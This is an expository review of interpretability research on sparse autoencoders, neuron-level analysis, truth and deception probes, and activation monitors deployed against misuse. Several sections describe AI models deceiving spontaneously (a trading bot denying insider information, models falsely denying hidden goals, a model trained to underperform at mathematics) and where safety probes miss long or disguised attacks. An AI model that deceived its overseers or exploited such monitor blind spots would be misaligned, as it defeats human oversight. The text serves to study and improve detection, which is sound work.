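Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, tested how well feature names would score on networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on these networks, named the features automatically and scored the names. In many settings, the scores and the usual measures of reconstruction were similar to those for the trained models.

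A network with random weights still carries information about the word it has just received. An SAE can pick this up, and "active on the word *bridge*" is then a true description that scores highly. In the Othello study, by contrast, probes recovered the board state much more accurately from the trained network than from the untrained one. Heap and colleagues' results mean that a high average score for the names is not evidence that the model learned the features or computes with them, though they don't say that SAE features in trained models are meaningless. They recommend routinely using a random network as a control and measuring how abstract the features are.

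### Comparing SAEs with ordinary probes

If a dictionary contains the concepts a model uses, it should help with practical tasks. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to build a detector of harmful intent in users' requests that would also work on unfamiliar data, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones.

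Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers also fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstructions, which gives the probe access to every feature. This probe again did worse on the unfamiliar requests, so the SAE had evidently lost some of the information about harm. After these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

A single task could give an unrepresentative result. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. Their senior author, Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind study. The main tests used activations from Gemma 2 9B. The researchers fitted a linear probe to the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two answers, and compared it with five standard methods applied to the raw activations.

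Kantamneni and colleagues compared two sets of methods, one with SAE probes and one without. For each task, they picked the method from each set that did best on a validation set, then measured its performance on separate test data. They did this because trying many SAEs and reporting only the best one would have been unfair, since some would do well by luck. When the methods had plenty of data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes made the average result slightly worse.

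The researchers had expected SAEs to do better under difficult conditions, where starting from the right concepts ought to make up for poor data. They cut the number of training examples to as few as two, made one answer very rare, or assigned random labels to as many as half the examples. On average, SAEs did not improve results in any of these conditions. On eight tasks with altered test data, SAEs often did worse than an ordinary probe.

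An apparent gain for SAE probes also shrank when they faced better competing probes. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones when they could use every token in a passage. Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes do this on 60 of their tasks, and they won 19.6 percent of the time, up from 2.2 percent. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers also tried competing probes that could use the whole passage, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 percent.

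SAEs helped Kantamneni and colleagues notice faults in their data. One of the most useful features for telling human writing from ChatGPT's was active mainly on punctuation, and ChatGPT's texts turned out to end with a full stop more often. DeepMind's team had also used SAEs to find accidental patterns like this. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find the same fault by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at where it scored highest. One SAE feature, however, outperformed the probes on sentences whose grammar labels were wrong in a standard dataset. It appeared to be active on ungrammatical text and often disagreed with the mistaken labels.

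A better dictionary might change these results, although the newer SAE designs showed no statistically significant improvement. The test is also indirect, since Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a complete list of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. A linear probe already has access to every direction in the activation, so with enough examples it doesn't need the list.

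### Features for reading and features for steering

SAEs had also done worse than simple methods on AxBench, a set of tests from 2025, both at detecting concepts and at steering a model towards them. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated verse from Stanford that makes fun of interpretability methods, cites this result. Its first complaint about SAEs is that training them is more art than science.

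Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* that part of the trouble was how researchers had chosen features. To steer towards a concept, researchers had looked for features that were active on texts about it. Arad and colleagues gave every feature two scores. The input score is high if the words that activate the feature match the words its direction promotes when applied directly to the model's output. The output score is high if strengthening the feature during a run makes the promoted words more likely.

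Features rarely scored high both for detecting a pattern in the input and for influencing the output. Discarding those with low output scores improved steering by a factor of two to three, which made SAEs competitive with methods that need labelled examples. Some of the features that had failed at steering were good detectors but had little direct influence on the next word. They may still be useful to the model, since an early feature may affect the output only through several later ones, and a test of which words it promotes would miss that.

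### Tracing how features affect one another

Attribution graphs are an attempt to recover these intermediate steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*, using a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, while a transcoder takes an MLP's input and approximates what the MLP would add to the residual stream. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. The researchers therefore learn what a feature contributes downstream as well as what activates it.

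To make a graph for one prompt, they proceed as follows:

1. They run the model normally and record its attention patterns, meaning how strongly each position attends to the others.
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features and hold the attention patterns fixed.
3. At each layer and position, they add an error term that makes up exactly for whatever the features got wrong.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one, and discard the weak connections.

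With attention fixed, the connections between features are simple multiplications:

contribution of feature s to feature t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the strength of s on this prompt, and wₛₜ is the total weight of the paths from s to t. If s has a strength of 3 and the weight is 0.5, s contributes 1.5 to the input of t. Without the error terms, the substitute model is a poor match for the original. In an 18-layer test model, the best transcoder produced the same top prediction as the original on about half of the prompts.

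Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph had features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin, which is consistent with the model computing the state first. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". Other groups have since found similar steps in smaller open models.

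### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues expected that a language model, which writes one token at a time, would compose a line of verse without planning its ending and look for a rhyme only at the last word. They gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph supported a different explanation. At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word and to some earlier words, such as "like", which introduces the comparison.

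The researchers changed these features at the line break and let the model write the line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They repeated the test on 25 poems with other words, and the line ended with the inserted word about 70 percent of the time. Anthropic researchers later repeated the experiment with readouts written as sentences.

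The feature's name was useful here but described only part of its role. A feature that is active on texts about rabbits would normally suggest that the text mentions a rabbit, but at the line break this one served as a plan. The researchers learned this by looking at where the feature was active and which later words depended on it, and then changing it. The same feature may do something else in a passage about pets.

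These were among the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Some of the computation is also left unexplained in the error terms. Each graph covers a single prompt, so a researcher who wants a general rule has to compare many of them.

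The number of feature activations is a problem, because a long conversation can contain millions of them, many about syntax or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a turn-averaged SAE, which is trained on the residual stream averaged over a single turn by a user or model. The researchers tried it on an exchange in which an assistant wrongly says that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. An ordinary SAE's top features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's top feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

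The researchers then had a language model evaluate the two kinds of SAE. Given the averaged features, it picked the right turn out of ten 74 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the ordinary features, which often contain telltale words. But it rated the averaged features as the better full description of a turn in 77 percent of comparisons. The averaged features make a conversation quicker to review, though a feature for wrong answers could describe the text without affecting what the model being studied does next.

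### Whether neurons were readable all along

Researchers had accepted the drawbacks of dictionaries because neurons seemed nearly impossible to interpret. In 2023, a rater at Anthropic could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron in a small model, and a project at OpenAI counted about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable. Several researchers now think the field gave up on neurons too early.

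In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as small and as faithful to the model as circuits made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used an MLP's output as the baseline. Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations before the MLP compresses them, which gives much smaller circuits.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made the larger claim in October 2026. Goodfire is an interpretability company that had itself used SAEs to steer a Llama model, as its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes. Cammarata had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* now calls that evidence a misreading. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1 where a feature for cars appeared to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. They thought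 the network was storing the car feature this way for later neurons to recover. But no later neuron reads that combination, and Cammarata knows of no second published circuit of the kind.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Cammarata estimates that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in the retrained network. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, Cammarata also found that smaller networks used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Superposition predicts that they would instead combine more unrelated things.

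For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. About 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. Many odd combinations of jobs seem to develop as neurons change during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

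Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of the chosen experts' neurons to zero on every pass, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. If so few neurons matter at a time, it may be possible to explain them one by one.

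They also sorted each neuron's strong activations by which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This goes further than naming a neuron from the texts that activate it most, because the description includes its role from the start. AI agents then wrote and tested the descriptions. Given only a description, a model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because even a vague description would often rule it out. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that substitution could repair.

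### The objections to Goodfire's case

The finding that pruning keeps 7.8 percent of active neurons comes from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Goodfire researchers did not prune the model's shared expert, which processes every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that including the shared expert raises the figure to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together would lower it to 12 percent for the same rise in error.

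inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within that 2.9 percent. In all four families of ordinary models, larger ones needed a smaller share. Among the Gemma 3 models, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The increase was sixfold in the Qwen3 family and 1.4-fold in Granite.

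These numbers are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one job, because a neuron can have a simple description and still be one of 286,000 that contribute to the next word. But they weaken the suggestion that networks are easy to understand as a whole, since we would still have to explain how those contributions combine. Cammarata concedes that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. The 2.9 percent figure is also open to question, because Bushnaq's warning about SAEs applies to pruning too. In a good model, a small rise in prediction error can correspond to a large loss of ability.

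The choice of texts matters as much as the threshold. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that descriptions that work on ordinary text are not enough, because researchers study networks partly to anticipate dangerous behaviour in new situations. The post recommends testing descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn within a single prompt, and checking whether they predict more than a reader could guess from the prompt.

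*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes blunter replies from three other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's inner workings. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the larger picture significantly. According to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

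The two sides may disagree partly because they are looking at different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. Space is much tighter in the stream because every layer has to write to it, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, Goodfire could be correct about neurons, and the stream could still need a dictionary or some other readout.

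Shone and Dunlap's results on neurons' effects support the case for studying neurons. In the samples they checked, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they gave neurons practical tests like those that SAEs had failed. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

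## Truth and deception probes: useful readings of an uncertain thing

Classifiers trained on labelled examples remain the best detectors of harmful text, but people have to supply the labels. They can usually agree on whether a text is harmful. They have much more trouble telling whether a language model has written something that contradicts information it holds. A probe that reliably detected such contradictions would be valuable even if nobody knew what role the underlying activity played in the model.

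### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth probe without using labels. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat human mistakes, but they hoped its activations would still separate true statements from false ones. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

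The researcher turns a question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activation for each version. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then converts each activation into a probability that the statement is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

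consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the confidence loss penalises uncertain answers. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. If both probabilities are 0.5, the losses are 0 and 0.25. Neither formula contains a label or specifies which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

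Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models' accuracy held up, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, so CCS seemed to have found something closer to the model's knowledge than to its answers.

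Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the two losses fit any yes-or-no property of a question equally well. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for every question with an odd number. Both losses would then be zero, even though the probe used no information about cats or mammals. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute the property, so they also ran experiments.

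One experiment used film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes could no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones, and many identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to identify Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

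A third experiment is more worrying for anyone relying on such a probe. In the prompt, Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but classified other topics well, so testing them only on other topics would not have revealed the problem. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

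Principal component analysis, which ignores consistency, made much the same predictions as CCS, so the consistency requirement evidently contributed little to CCS's predictions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the problem as one of salience, because subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. The critics' own label is also uncertain, since Farquhar and colleagues point out that the "Alice" probes may track only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt.

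### Directions that change the answer

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) returned to labeled statements, choosing ones that leave little room for dispute, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They worked with Llama 2 models and took care to separate truth from plausibility. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model assigns France the highest probability of any country, so the likely ending makes the statement false. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at classifying statements as true or false on some datasets of this kind, which suggests that the models represent more than plausibility.

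To find where a statement's truth might affect the model's output, the researchers patched activations between two prompts. One contained "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and the other "The city of Toronto is in Canada", each followed by a request for a verdict on the statement. Activations over the statement's last word and full stop carried information that affected the verdict, so the researchers trained their probes there. They then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, to see whether the verdict would change. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated the altered statements as confidently as real examples of the opposite kind.

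They obtained the directions in two ways, by fitting an ordinary linear classifier and by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The scores below are for probes trained on statements about cities and tested on Spanish translations.

| Model | Source of the direction | False made true | True made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Linear classifier | 0.13 | 0.19 |
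| Llama 2 13B | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 70B | Linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 70B | Difference of averages | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The two kinds of probe classified the test statements about equally well, so accuracy didn't reveal the large difference in the smaller model. More surprisingly, a direction that separates likely from unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model, though it was generally a poor truth detector. This may be because truth and probability are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements, but Marks and Tegmark list the result among the questions they couldn't answer.

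They also concede that simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". The direction may also differ between subjects. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions, so a probe fitted to one kind could label true statements of the other kind false, and false ones true. In the 70B model, both kinds separated along the same direction.

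*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model would learn such a direction. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it began to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions because a false statement is a sign that more will follow. If large models use truth directions in this way, the directions help them judge how reliable a text is. That would give the directions a function, but it wouldn't tell us how they behave when a model misleads a user.

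### Splitting a truth probe into features

Marks and Tegmark's interventions test a direction as a whole. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a truth direction affect the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, instructed it to respond deceptively, and had it answer "True" or "False". Their probe, which came from Bürger and colleagues (2024), separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

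The design has five steps:

1. The researchers run a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activation at the last token of the prompt, in layer 20.
2. They rank the features by how closely their directions align with the probe's.
3. They rank the same features by sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change in a feature's strength alters the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False".
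4. They form three groups of equal size: features near the top of both rankings (shared), features near the top of the probe's ranking only (probe-only), and random ones.
5. They ablate one group and count how many answers flip.

The 100 features most aligned with the probe and the 100 to which the answer was most sensitive had 12 in common. Chance would give fewer than one, so the overlap is real but small. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing probe-only features flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown.

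The gap between 27 and 6 percent is the most favourable comparison. When the researchers derived the rankings from half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2 percent for shared features, 8.5 percent for probe-only features and 1.0 percent for random ones. The effect peaked at 31 percent with 96 shared features and fell to 10 percent with all 126, because the lowest-ranked features push the answer the other way.

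A comparison of other sets makes the result easier to interpret. Each set contains 16 features, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's reading | 17.6% |
| Shared features | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% |
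| Random features | 0.8% |

The title overstates the result, because the probe's direction as a whole clearly affects the answers. The attempt to find the important features from the probe's weights alone failed. A feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active, and removing such a feature changes nothing. The researchers chose the best-performing set, at 17.6 percent, by considering both alignment and activity, without using any information about the model's answers.

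This also casts doubt on their explanation for the shared features, which is that the overlap picks out features that are both active and aligned. Neither ranking measures activity, and by their own figures sensitivity is almost unrelated to activity (correlation 0.07). It remains unclear why the overlap works better than either list.

The model's answers to 86 of the 800 statements changed from "True" to "False", and only 4 changed the other way. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features carry evidence for "True", so removing them makes the model more likely to answer "False" whether or not the statement is true. The intervention therefore did not make the model honest, and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 percent.

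The count of 86 to 4 exaggerates the effect, however, because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. Of those answers, 12 percent flipped, compared with 4 percent of the "False" answers. That difference still fits the explanation, but it is far less lopsided.

These results come from one model, one layer, one autoencoder and a task with one-word answers. The model did not deceive consistently, since 40 percent of its answers were correct despite the instruction. The researchers tried to repeat the analysis on Qwen3-8B with a probe for cheating in computer code, but the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26 percent of that probe's signal. They could therefore learn little about the original probe by removing features.

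They also had to leave out a second truth probe, an ordinary linear classifier, because its most important features depended on a training setting. When they changed that setting, the probe's accuracy on the training data stayed at 98 percent or more, but only about four of its thirty most important features remained in the top thirty. This matters beyond their experiment because there may be no single answer to which features an accurate probe relies on.

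### From false statements to deception

A model can write something false by mistake, or because a user asked for fiction. The more serious worry is strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. It then tested the probes in scenarios where the model deceives without being told to, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes. In one, the model acts as a trading bot, receives an inside tip and may trade on it against company policy. If it does, its boss asks whether it had inside information.

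The usefulness of such a probe depends on two rates. Recall is the share of deceptive cases it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. A probe with a high AUROC can still have low recall when the false positive rate is kept low, as *AgentDecept* (2026) shows. Its probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the positive cases. At 1 percent, it caught only 18.9 percent. Suppose an auditor applied those rates to 10,000 cases, ten of them deceptive. The looser threshold would catch about six of the ten and raise about 200 false alarms, while the stricter one would catch about two and raise about 100.

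In the same experiment, the agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of what the agents had done. The probe must therefore have used something that can be inferred from the record, such as a mismatch between an agent's actions and its report, rather than Gemini's intentions. That is useful to an auditor, but the probe detects deception in the text a model is reading and doesn't show whether that model is itself being deceptive.

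Other work suggests that deception isn't a single thing to detect. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) removed one deception direction after another, much as amnesic probing did with grammar, and found between 20 and nearly 100 directions depending on the model. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that earlier probes flagged honest answers as deceptive and picked up accidental patterns. The wording of the instructions used to produce the training examples accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in the probes' performance. They recommend separate probes for different kinds of deception.

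Some more recent results are better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on eight models that researchers had given hidden goals. The probes had to detect when a model falsely denied its goal, a type of falsehood absent from their training data. On five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. On a model trained to underperform at mathematics, it was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and a user could not have predicted this from the better results.

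Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that anyone has suitable examples for testing deception detectors. Their criticism covers the scenarios in the paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which Chughtai co-wrote. In the trading scenario, the prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a bot called Alpha. The model may be misleading its boss, or it may be playing a character who misleads a boss, in which case it isn't trying to deceive the real user.

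In another test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When asked separately who had probably written prompts from this collection, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

Written reasoning can provide clearer labels, because models sometimes state an intention to deceive. But a researcher who relies on those statements will label all unstated deception as honest. A high score on the resulting test therefore doesn't show whether a probe detects deception or only talk about it.

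### Probes in deployed systems

Companies have used probes for an easier problem, recognising requests for dangerous help. A second language model could read every conversation instead, but Anthropic estimated in 2025 that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet would add about 25 percent to the cost of running Sonnet. A probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed.

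*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on the model's activations scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the two scores count almost equally in the final decision.

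The labels used to train such a probe describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge each token as it appears, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The researchers therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so that the probe was not penalized for calling a harmless opening harmless. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single spike would not block a harmless answer.

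In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. At most about one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe passed on were therefore refused. The extra computation was 3.5 percent of what the previous generation of classifiers needed. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system, made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous system. The comparison is encouraging, although one discovery is too few to estimate the rate precisely.

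The improvement in refusals is harder to judge because the baseline figures differ. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the earlier system's increase in refusals of harmless queries as 0.38 percent. The paper's own comparison gives 0.073 percent for the previous generation on production traffic, and from that baseline the fall to 0.05 percent is much smaller. Two versions without a probe refused slightly less, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent, but needed many times more compute.

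Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports error rates for different kinds of traffic. Its findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier. All figures are percentages.

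| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.05 | 11.41 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 47.56 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 10.07 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 43.39 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 6.71 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 42.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.09 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 20.65 |

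The first two probes did reasonably well on short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones, in which a harmful request sat among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. The linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a 90-token request in a 900,000-token prompt carries one ten-thousandth of the weight in the average. The selected probe computes scores over windows of ten tokens and reports the highest. Taking a maximum raises the risk of false alarms on long prompts, because a single high score can trigger one. One design of this kind missed no long attacks but flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts.

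Combining a probe with Gemini worked best. The probe decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to Gemini. This gave a slightly lower error than Gemini alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide. The researchers deliberately made the test sets different from the training data, so these results aren't estimates of how often the deployed system errs.

Probes are still weak against disguised attacks. For cyberattacks, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists accuracy first among the problems that keep probes from being widely adopted, because legitimate defensive work looks so much like an attack. It also notes that scoring every token is practical only if engineers build the probe into the software that runs the model.

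### Whether prediction is enough

Researchers can use a probe without explaining what it reads, because a detector only has to predict, and a feature can predict misuse without causing anything. Smith and colleagues accept that a feature that merely accompanies lying would still be a good input for a lie detector. Cunningham and colleagues report no test of whether Claude uses what their probe reads, but the probe is useful as a first filter without one. Demanding such a test could lead researchers to discard good detectors. For example, the linear classifier that Marks and Tegmark fitted to the 13B model barely changed the model's verdicts, but it still told true statements from false ones.

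Critics reply that a probe learns a correlation, and nobody can predict when a correlation will stop holding without knowing what produces it. Smith and colleagues argue that a detector will work on new cases only if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it deceives, which may not be the case. Their example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each move through general search, with no part of it representing "discovered attack". A probe would then have nothing stable to detect, even though an opponent could see the pattern.

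The reply is right about the Alice probes, which failed because the direction represented something other than knowledge. It doesn't fit Google DeepMind's probes, which failed on long prompts because of how they combined scores. Researchers discovered that failure by testing on long prompts and fixed it by changing the design. Knowing what Gemini does with the information would not have helped much.

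The two cases differ in whether anyone can recognise a failure. Security experts can label a request for an attack, and testers can keep inventing new ones, so a company can find out where its probe has stopped working and retrain it. For strategic deception, Smith and colleagues stress that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They claim only that nobody can currently check whether present probes work on real strategic deception, not that the probes will fail.

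Evidence about function is therefore most useful for deception probes, where it would have to substitute for missing examples. That evidence is limited so far. Removing a truth direction from Gemma changes some one-word answers, which shows that the direction matters in that task, but not that it would be active in a more capable model that was trying to mislead its evaluators. To show that, researchers would need to know what activates the direction as well as what it changes.

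## Natural language autoencoders: activations turned into sentences

A deception probe outputs a number for one property that its designers chose in advance. A sentence can convey much more, including things nobody thought to look for, so researchers have trained language models to take another model's activations as input and write about them. These descriptions are far easier to read than a list of dictionary features. But they look like reports by the model under study, so readers can easily forget that a second model wrote them.

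### Putting questions to an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about the originals' activations. The prompt contains a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", and a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the activation v is added to the oracle's own vector h at the placeholder, rescaled to match its length:

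h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about instructions given to the original model, some were yes-or-no classifications, and some asked for the words just before or after the activation.

One test used models that other researchers had trained to play Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The word does not appear in the prompt, but the oracle named it 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method.

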